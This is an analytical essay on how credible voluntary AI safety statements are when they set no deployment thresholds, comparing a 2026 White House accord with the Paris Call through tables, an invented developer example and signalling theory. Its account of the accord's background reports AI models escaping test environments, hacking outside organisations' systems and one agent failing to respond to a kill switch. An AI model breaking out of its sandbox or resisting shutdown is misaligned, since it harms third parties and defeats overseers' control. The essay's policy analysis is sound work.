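# How credible are voluntary AI safety statements that leave out contested questions such as deployment thresholds?

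## What voluntary safety statements are, and what a deployment threshold is

A voluntary AI safety statement is a public text in which AI companies promise precautions that no law requires. A joint statement is one that several companies sign, sometimes with governments. Most joint statements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the serious harm these models could do, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

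Companies have signed a series of voluntary safety statements since 2023. The two latest are the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call of November. Six companies signed the accord with President Trump in September 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Seven companies backed the Paris Call, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The statements make similar promises of internal controls, outside audits and incident reports. Signatories rarely specify a deployment threshold, which is the level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. The question here is how credible a safety statement is without one.

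### Statements, policies, standards and laws

Four kinds of document contain promises or rules about AI safety. They differ in who writes them, who can change them and what happens to a company that breaks them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Several companies, often with a government as host | The signatories together, though any one of them can simply stop complying | Bad press and the displeasure of the host government |
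| Company safety policy | The company | The company | Whatever the company has laid down for itself, unless a law attaches a penalty |
| Technical standard | A committee of a standards body, usually with industry members | The committee | Loss of a certificate, or of customers who insist on one |
| Law | A legislature, with regulators filling in detail | The legislature or the regulator | A fine, a court order or a ban |

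No one is really responsible for a joint statement after it is signed. In November 2024, with a new US president about to take office, reporters asked sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments whether they would stick to them. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that only some explicitly said they would, and that Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Not answering didn't mean a company had withdrawn, but the companies had no obligation to answer.

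A company safety policy, also known as a frontier safety framework, sets out which capabilities a single developer considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. These policies are far more detailed than any joint statement, but each company can change its own whenever it likes, including the thresholds that others rely on. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from roughly the first seven months of 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models were nearing or reaching the framework's most serious thresholds, according to Axios'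 *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rewrite does not necessarily weaken a policy. OpenAI announced stronger monitoring at the same time, and a policy written in 2023 could hardly anticipate the models of 2026.

A technical standard specifies in detail how to do something, such as run a particular test or store a sensitive file. Anthropic suggests in its policy that standards bodies and auditors could review developers' safety arguments through voluntary arrangements for now, but that governance by third parties would be better in the long run.

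Laws on frontier AI so far rely heavily on companies' own policies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses where to set them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it describes how companies can meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. Its signatories promise to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and to go ahead with a model only if they find the risk acceptable.

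Companies have responded by putting their legal duties and voluntary commitments in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, and left the practices that go beyond the law in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents. Readers therefore have to check which document a promise is in to know whether it binds the company.

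### The parts of a deployment threshold

A deployment threshold is a stated level of capability or risk above which a company may not release a model, or may release it only with specified safeguards. An invented example shows what a complete one needs. Imagine a developer called Pellworth, whose staff fear that its next model could help amateurs attack the systems that run a town's water supply. Pellworth's policy reads roughly like this:

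- The capability in question is how far the model enables a person with no security training to take over a water utility's control system.
- To test it, forty such volunteers each get two days with the model and a replica of a utility's network. Pellworth switches off the model's habit of refusing harmful requests, because a determined attacker may find a way round it.
- If eight or more of the forty gain control of the pumps, the model has crossed the threshold.
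- Above that level, Pellworth must have a filter that stops at least 99 of every 100 attack requests written by a hired team of testers.
- The head of safety decides whether the filter has passed, and only the board can overrule her.
- If the filter is not ready, the model stays unreleased, employees may use it only on isolated machines, and Pellworth informs a government institute within a week.

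If eleven volunteers succeed and the filter stops 94 requests in 100, the head of safety has to hold the model back. If engineers improve the filter six weeks later so that it stops 99 in 100, she can release the model. An outsider who saw the two test results and the release date could tell whether Pellworth had kept its word, without knowing anyone's motives.

If the third item were replaced with a promise only to "take the results into account", Pellworth could make any decision after eleven successes and still keep its promise. If the last item were removed instead, the company would still have to build a filter, but it would not have said what happens to a finished model that customers are waiting for while the filter falls short.

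Real policies are looser than Pellworth's. OpenAI rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given them. The company promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. This has most of the parts of a threshold, but "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave the level to OpenAI's judgement. xAI's policy, as METR quotes it, does include a number. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That figure measures the safeguard by how often the model answers, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would help a poisoner.

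METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting a deployment in nine, but not the same nine. Magic, a developer of coding models, had thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment, while the South Korean company Naver had such conditions but no thresholds.

Legislators and regulators have often based thresholds instead on the amount of computation used to train a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting duty at 10²⁶. Developers can count computation easily and estimate it before training starts. But it only approximates danger, and crossing either figure brings extra duties without barring a release,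 so a computation threshold could not replace Pellworth's eight volunteers.

### What joint statements tend to leave open

Pellworth could write its threshold alone, but five or six competitors drafting a common text would have to agree on every item, and they tend to leave the same questions unanswered.

- Where does the threshold lie? A low one keeps useful models off the market and a high one lets dangerous models through, and the available tests often cannot show which side of the line a model is on.
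- Does it also cover training and internal use? A model can do damage before any customer touches it, but restrictions inside the company slow down the research that its next product depends on.
- Who decides? The developer knows the model best and also loses the most from a delay, while an outside body has less to lose and usually knows less.
- Does a rival's release change it? A company that waits alone may give up its market without making anyone safer, yet if every company reserves the right to follow a less careful competitor, one reckless release can free them all.
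- What follows a breach? A penalty would give the promise some weight, and would also give every company's lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague or refuse to sign.

These disputes are all at least partly sincere. On the first, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not establish from those tests that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. A less patient competitor could have concluded from the same results that they were unnecessary.

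Opinion on internal use has shifted in response to events. In OpenAI's framework, the "High" level requires safeguards before deployment, and the "Critical" level above it also requires them during development. In August 2026, after an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) drew attention to the risks of building and testing models inside the company, which a threshold applied only at release would not cover.

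The companies have mostly left the final decision to the chief executive. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. They would share it with the board and a separate trust before going ahead, which is a much weaker check than needing the board's consent.

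### Two meanings of credibility

When people call a safety statement credible, they may mean that the signatories will do what they promised, or that doing it would reduce the risk the statement addresses. People easily confuse the two, but signatories can be very likely to keep a promise that would do little to reduce the risk.

Say that Pellworth and four rivals sign a text in which each promises to hire an external auditor, an outside body that checks whether a company's controls exist and work, and to publish a yearly summary of the findings. All five do so on time. Then Pellworth, which in this version has no threshold of its own, releases the model that let eleven volunteers take over the pumps, with the filter that stops 94 requests in 100. The auditor confirms that the filter exists and performs as documented. Pellworth has kept every promise it made, and the town's water is hardly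 any safer than it would have been without the statement. (Perhaps a little safer, since an auditor may find a fault that the engineers missed.)

The opposite case is a promise that would greatly reduce risk if the company kept it, but that outsiders have reason to doubt. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company has since turned some of those commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen when it withdrew the unconditional promise.

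Researchers can at least partly measure the first kind of credibility. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies against their 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, using the companies' public disclosures. A company that keeps a promise without disclosing that it did so scores badly on such a measure, and even a perfect score would not show whether the promises were the right ones.

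When a promise is vague, no one can measure whether its signatories keep it. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Olson complained in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that the closing statement, which governments had signed, set hazy goals such as "trustworthy" AI, and that it should have had clearer capability thresholds to trigger further audits. A goal like "trustworthy" doesn't define what would count as breaking the promise, or when.

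### Three arguments about partial agreement

Supporters of joint statements argue that partial agreement is progress, because it spreads good practice and gives later rules something to build on. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, as saying that the Seoul commitments of 2024 help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Sceptics reply that such texts serve the industry, either by steering later law towards what companies already do (a form of regulatory capture) or by persuading legislators that they can wait (regulatory pre-emption). A third argument is that companies can govern themselves on whatever the joint text leaves out. Anthropic makes a version of this argument when it credits its policy with pushing it to build stronger safeguards and with prompting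 OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months, though that is the company's assessment of its own work. The three arguments are not mutually exclusive. An agreement on audits could improve what companies do and, in the same year, make a bill that would have set a threshold seem less urgent.

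## What the joint statements of 2026 promise and what they leave out

The White House accord and the Paris Call both followed a run of incidents in which AI models entered computer systems without permission. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* recounts how, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an evaluation and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Another OpenAI agent targeted an Australian government website. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) connects the accord to public fear after such hacks and to the approaching November elections. In a Quinnipiac University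 poll, more than seven in ten voters had said they preferred candidates who back stricter AI guardrails.

The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents happened during tests, which is probably why both texts cover training as well as deployment.

### The White House accord

Trump published the accord, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on Truth Social on 29 September after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so that term in the title does not limit the accord to machines cleverer than people.

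Its core is a set of four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
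- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

Only the first item concerns the models directly. The internal team and the auditor check whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. So a developer with modest controls could pass the audit more easily than one with ambitious controls.

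Suppose Pellworth, the invented developer whose model helped eleven of forty volunteers take over a water utility's pumps, had signed the accord and had no threshold of its own. Its monitoring would pick up the eleven successes, the internal team and the auditor would confirm that the monitoring worked, and the result would go to the board committee, which has to ensure that the company remedies "any issues". A cautious committee might decide that the eleven successes were an issue and hold the model back, but a less cautious one could decide that the issue was a missing warning on the product page and still claim to have kept the accord.

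The phrase "in unintended ways" in the clause on hacking fits the incidents of the summer, when models broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack, but it fits deliberate misuse badly. Pellworth's volunteers intend the attack, and the model does what they ask. Unless "unintended" means unintended by the developer, only the general promise to monitor cybersecurity covers such attacks.

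Critics have focused on the accord's verbs. The signatories write that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because no one could show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way. The firmer word "will" appears only where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

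The four layers are a promise, though a clumsily drafted one. In the closing lines, the signatories call the controls and audits critical, whether or not any law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Changing every "should" to "shall" would not help much. Pellworth would have to monitor its model, audit the monitoring and report to its board, but it could still release the model.

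The companies are to set "standards" at their regular meetings, so they could agree on a common threshold later, but nothing in the accord puts thresholds on the agenda. The signatories also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but "these steps" refers only to the controls and audits. A law that copied the accord exactly would therefore not specify a level of danger at which a company had to stop.

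Companies and officials may have settled more in private. In early August, the government met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, but it has not made its rulebook public, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). If the rulebook contains a deployment threshold, outsiders cannot use it to check whether companies comply.

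### The milestones of 3 December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and the White House issued a statement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the statement's main points. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes one passage at greater length.

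The companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls that monitor their models, all by 31 December 2026. They "committed" to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

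These dates make parts of the accord checkable for the first time, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. The promise about the board committee is the weakest, because a company that aimed for January has kept its word even if the committee first meets in March. The vagueness is odd, since a company controls its own board's calendar far more than it controls the supply of qualified auditors.

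The controls have no completion date. By the end of December a company has to produce only a plan for them, and a plan with a timeline that runs to 2029 could meet that deadline. The order is also odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards and may have little to audit against for at least some weeks. There could be a good reason to bring auditors in early, since they can point out gaps in the draft standards, but they would later be checking rules they had helped to write.

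If all six companies adopt one common set of "minimum internal standards", they could include a deployment threshold in it, which would be a bigger step than anything in the accord so far. But the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own standards, which would change little from the companies' existing safety policies. The passages of the White House statement quoted by the two outlets call for an announcement only of the roadmap. They don't require a company to publish its standards, name its auditor or release the auditor's findings.

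Officials and companies also discussed at the meeting whether recent discoveries by AI companies endanger the cryptography that protects computer systems. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be correct, but it is a judgement about how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders cannot check it because the accord does not state an acceptable level.

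### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty heads of government, executives, researchers and other participants, in Paris and by video. Several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, reproduced in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The call is longer than the accord and includes duties for governments as well as companies.

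Its most striking promise is that developers will install "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model "within their control", even one still in training or used only by their own staff. But the developers name no capability, test result or incident that would oblige them to use these mechanisms, so a company could comply fully with this clause without ever shutting a model down.

The promise still has some value, because a working "kill switch" evidently can't be taken for granted. Tom's Hardware reports that in September OpenAI paused testing after an agent failed to respond to one. The promise also covers models that no customer has used. But it is limited by the phrase "within their control", because a developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot stop the copies. The developers "acknowledge" that people may remove a model's safeguards, and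 that it is important to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but they promise no particular measure against it.

Developers also commit, without conditions, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their next commitment is conditional: they will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". No one is named to decide what is appropriate. A company that admits few outside evaluators today could argue that this is its existing practice.

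The American signatories accepted a firmer duty in the accord, which requires them to have an auditor and, since December, sets a deadline for having one. But the evaluators in the Paris Call are more likely to notice that a model is too dangerous to release, because they examine the models, while the accord's auditor examines the company's controls.

The Paris Call comes closest to setting a deployment threshold in its commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This leaves the question to governments. The signatories have promised to respect any level above which a national authority requires developers to withhold a model, but if no authority sets one, they have no threshold to comply with. The word "recognized" could extend the commitment beyond the law, because an authority could recognise a voluntary industry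 standard, which the signatories would then have promised to follow.

It is unclear which authority is the competent one. A model trained in California and sold in Norway might fall under the United States, Norway or both. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and the United States did not sign. The thresholds that California's SB 53 requires may not count, since California is not a national authority. The sentence's subject, "we", covers both prime ministers and chief executives, so it is hard to say who would be at fault if a company ignored a standard.

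The wording on governance and incidents is even looser. Developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management and are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight. The signatories promise little on incidents, recognising only the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

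Two other promises could matter more in the long run. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols and stress test results. If they do, outsiders could compare different companies' models, and any common threshold would need comparable tests. But the companies may disagree with everyone else about which findings are sensitive, and the signatories have not named anyone to settle such disputes. Governments also commit to offering confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation. Employees are often the only people outside management who would know that a company had ignored its own test results.

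The Paris Call acknowledges several predecessors, including a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched that call on 21 September, and 22 political leaders endorsed it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It is bolder than the Paris Call, and no company was asked to agree to it. The leaders want mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They also ask UN member states to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. They do not say what the thresholds should be, but they treat them as something governments need to define. The Paris Call, which Finland and Norway signed alongside companies seven weeks later,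 includes neither the thresholds nor the mandatory tests.

### Who signed and who stayed away

Governments have published different lists of the Paris signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Dutch page, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and the civil-society groups. It lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

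According to the Canadian page, the statement is open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra countries on the Dutch page but not the missing company. Libnanews's figure of seven companies refers to those that took part in the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) confirms that executives of seven companies attended in person or by video.

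The wording also differs between copies. The French copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the priorities on which participants want immediate results, as does the Dutch copy. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management but not verification, the word sceptics would least like to lose. The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, but anyone who wants to hold the signatories to the text needs to know which version they signed.

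*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. xAI and Nvidia are not listed as either signatories or non-signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore the only companies that have signed both the accord and the Paris Call, and the latter's promises on shutdown and disclosure do not cover the accord's other four signatories.

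A week later, in mid-November, the United States did sign an international text, the San Francisco Declaration. It joined the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries in committing to protect the sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains on which AI depends, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Unlike the Paris Call, which is about protecting people from AI, the declaration is mainly about securing the technology against other people.

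### The clauses side by side

The table covers the main promises in both texts and includes the December milestones as part of the accord. "None" means the signatories stated none.

| Promise | Measurable level | Date | Who checks | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House accord** | | | | |
| Controls that monitor models and prevent unintended hacking | None | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; no date for the controls | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | The company fixes the "issues" |
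| Minimum internal standards for the controls | None so far | 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Internal team | Team exists or not | 31 December 2026 | Board committee receives its reports | None |
| External auditor or evaluator | Hired or not | 31 December 2026 | Board committee receives its reports | None |
| Independent board committee | Has met or not | "Will aim" for 31 January 2027 | None | None |
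| Meetings on standards and best practices | None | "Regularly" | None | None |
| **Paris Call** | | | | |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | None, and no trigger for using them | None | None | None |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | None | None | None | None |
| Support for independent evaluation | None; "as appropriate" | None | Qualified independent evaluators | None |
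| Compliance with recognised safety standards | Whatever national authorities set or recognise | None | National authorities, with third-party evaluators | None in the text; national law may have one |
| Publication of evaluation findings in a shared repository | None; "non-sensitive" findings only | None | None | None |
| Sharing of information on serious incidents | None; classification still to be aligned | None | None | None |

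The accord's measurable commitments all concern whether a body exists or has met, not what a model can do. The Paris Call deals more directly with models but sets no dates. Reports under the accord go to the company's board committee and stay inside the company, and the accord has no equivalent to the Paris Call's incident sharing.

The 2026 texts partly settle one question that joint statements tend to leave open, which is when the commitments apply. Both texts apply during training, and the Paris Call explicitly mentions internal use. The other questions stay open because neither text sets a threshold at which a company must withhold a model, gives a person or body the power to withhold it, includes a rule for what happens when a competitor releases something similar, or sets a penalty.

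### How critics and signatories responded

CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement, and Stanciuc's report points out that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi summit declaration earlier in 2026, in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI"). It was already arguing for shared limits in 2025, when its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, helped launch a call for international "red lines" that more than 200 former heads of state, Nobel laureates and others supported. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes him as saying that if countries could not agree on what they wanted from AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do". He argued that some harms may be irreversible, so limits set after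 the first disaster would come too late. The campaign asked for a consensus by the end of 2026.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, also finds the Paris Call toothless, but for another reason. He told Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that it lacked regulators to follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* likewise finds it unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the two countries that lead in AI.

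A regulator with only the Paris Call to enforce could punish a company that disclosed nothing, but it would have no grounds for stopping a release. With a shared limit but no regulator, journalists and researchers could at least see when a company had crossed the limit. The lack of a shared limit, which Segerie points out, therefore seems a more basic problem than the lack of a regulator, although without enforcement companies may abandon a limit the first time it causes an expensive delay.

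*AISN #83*, from the US-based Center for AI Safety, is less dismissive of the accord. It argues that the four layers go little further than what leading developers had already promised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". That comparison is fair for those two companies, but the accord may go further for signatories that had made no such offer.

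The group thought the regular meetings could be the most important part of the accord. Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, and Amodei, who wants the companies to pace their development together, has said they would need a narrow government waiver to discuss it. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and how fast they improve. If the accord works as the waiver Amodei wanted, the companies could discuss subjects they now have legal reasons to avoid, perhaps including thresholds. But the group only raised this as a possibility, and a sentence in a document without legal force may well not protect them.

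In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" because he saw in it a path towards a standard of self-regulation. He also wrote that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Although he favours self-regulation, he agrees with critics who distrust it that the accord is unfinished.

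Trump defended it as "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and told reporters that it was "morally binding". He believes the companies understand that they need to police themselves. The third layer was a real concession by his administration. Eastland explains that officials had been wary of the groups best suited to evaluate models, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Zuckerberg wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had now committed to controls and several layers of review, and that this should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. A single company's policy cannot offer that breadth, but breadth is little evidence of how much each company will do.

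Macron made a similar case for the Paris Call. In a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he said he had secured "commitments from everyone" on independent assessment, alerts after serious incidents and developer accountability. The French presidency went further, calling it the first declaration in which companies committed to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments of 2024, which companies from several continents signed and which the Paris Call itself cites.

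Other governments defended the call as a basis for technical cooperation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and wants to take the subject to the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan supported closer exchange on risk assessment but, Libnanews reports, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. A government that wants to keep that freedom has good reason to prefer standards that each national authority sets or recognises for itself over a single threshold for everybody.

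## What a signature tells outsiders

Zuckerberg treated the signatures as evidence when he argued that the accord should give people more confidence. Outsiders can't watch a company decide whether to release a model, so they have to judge how careful it is from what it does in public, such as signing safety statements. How much a signature should reassure them depends mostly on whether a careless company would have signed too.

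### How far a signature should change an opinion

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)*

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that a company is careful, in the sense that it would withhold a dangerous model even if the delay were expensive. The odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The company then signs a general statement in favour of good controls. If 98% of careful companies and 95% of careless ones would sign it, the signature multiplies the odds by 98 ÷ 95, or about 1.03. That raises them to 0.69, a probability of about 41%.

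Companies would be less willing to sign a text that committed each of them to a published deployment threshold. Some careful companies would refuse, perhaps because they think the threshold is in the wrong place, but a much larger share of careless ones would refuse. If 70% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones would sign, a careful company is 3.5 times as likely to sign as a careless one, and a signature raises the probability that a company is careful from 40% to 70%.

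The same rule applies to companies that refuse:

| Text | Careful companies that would sign | Careless companies that would sign | Chance that a signatory is careful | Chance that a refuser is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 98% | 95% | 41% | 21% |
| Costly | 70% | 20% | 70% | 20% |

These numbers are illustrative, and a supporter of general statements could reasonably dispute the 95%. If only 60% of careless companies would accept even a general text, a signature on it would raise the probability from 40% to 52%. So two people who read the accord the same way can still disagree about what a signature on it is worth, because they make different guesses about how many careless companies would accept it.

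Given the table's numbers, refusing the general text is much stronger evidence than signing it, because hardly anyone refuses. But real refusals often have other explanations. Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did the United States. An American company might stay away from a French initiative for reasons unrelated to how it treats dangerous models.

Signing many general texts isn't much stronger evidence than signing one. Five signatures, each with a ratio of 1.03, would raise the probability from 40% to about 44%, and only if each is independent evidence. But a company that signed the first text for good publicity would probably sign the next four for the same reason.

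### Costly signals

In economics, a costly signal is an action that reveals something about the person who takes it because others would find it too hard to imitate. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) applies the idea to education. Employers cannot directly see which applicants are able, but a degree can distinguish them because able people find it easier to complete. The lecture slides *Signaling* point out that Spence's theory assumes education has no effect on productivity, so a degree is informative only because less able people would find it harder to get.

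For a signature to show outsiders which companies are careful, signing has to cost careless companies more. For example, a reputation for care might be worth $100 million to any AI company, in contracts and in goodwill from regulators. A strict threshold might cost a careful company only $60 million in lost flexibility, since it would have delayed its dangerous models anyway. It might cost a careless company $150 million in delays that it would otherwise have avoided. The careful company would then sign and the careless one wouldn't, so outsiders could tell them apart. If the threshold were so strict that it cost the careful company $120 million and the careless one $300 million, neither would sign, and outsiders couldn't tell which was careful.

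An external auditor might cost a careful company and a careless one the same $5 million, so both would hire one. The accord's auditor requirement may well improve what companies do, but outsiders learn little about a company's character from its willingness to pay the fee unless the company also expects the auditor to find problems. Specific promises also expose companies to legal liability if they break them, and this risk may be greater for careless companies.

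Reading signals in this way is difficult in practice. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) discusses a related theory by Spence, in which better manufacturers offer larger warranties, and notes that buyers need to know how warranties correlate with quality. Buyers of washing machines can learn this from thousands of breakdowns. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and outsiders have rarely been able to see whether one of them withheld a dangerous model when it mattered. Anyone who judges an AI company by its signatures therefore has to guess the percentages, as in the table above.

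### Cheap talk and vague language

Cheap talk, the opposite of a costly signal, is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and doesn't bind them to anything. It can still be informative if the two sides want roughly the same thing. For example, a passenger telling a taxi driver where to go is cheap talk, but the driver has good reason to believe it.

The harder case is a sender whose interests partly differ from the listener's. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a sender reveals only which of several broad categories the truth falls into. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the published proof that these categories exist, but confirmed the theorem and corrected the proof.)

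Their simplest example has a uniform distribution of possibilities and quadratic losses. In one AI version, a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 (far too dangerous to release) to 1 (harmless), while a regulator considers every value equally likely. After hearing from the developer, the regulator decides how much freedom to allow the model on the same scale. The regulator wants the freedom to match the safety exactly, while the developer wants it to be higher by an amount *b*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the freedom allowed and the freedom it wanted.

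Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the model's safety is 0.5. The developer wants a freedom of 0.6, so it would report 0.6 if the regulator believed exact figures. The regulator knows this and would discount the report, which would give the developer a reason to exaggerate further, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

Statements that use only two broad categories can stay truthful, because exaggerating would change the regulator's response by a large amount. Suppose the developer says "risky" if its model's safety is below 0.3 and "safe" if it is above. The regulator then grants a freedom equal to the middle of the stated category, which is 0.15 for "risky" and 0.65 for "safe". A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants 0.3. It tells the truth because 0.15 is a little too low for it, while the 0.65 it would get by lying is much too high. The boundary is at 0.3 because a developer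 whose model is exactly there wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

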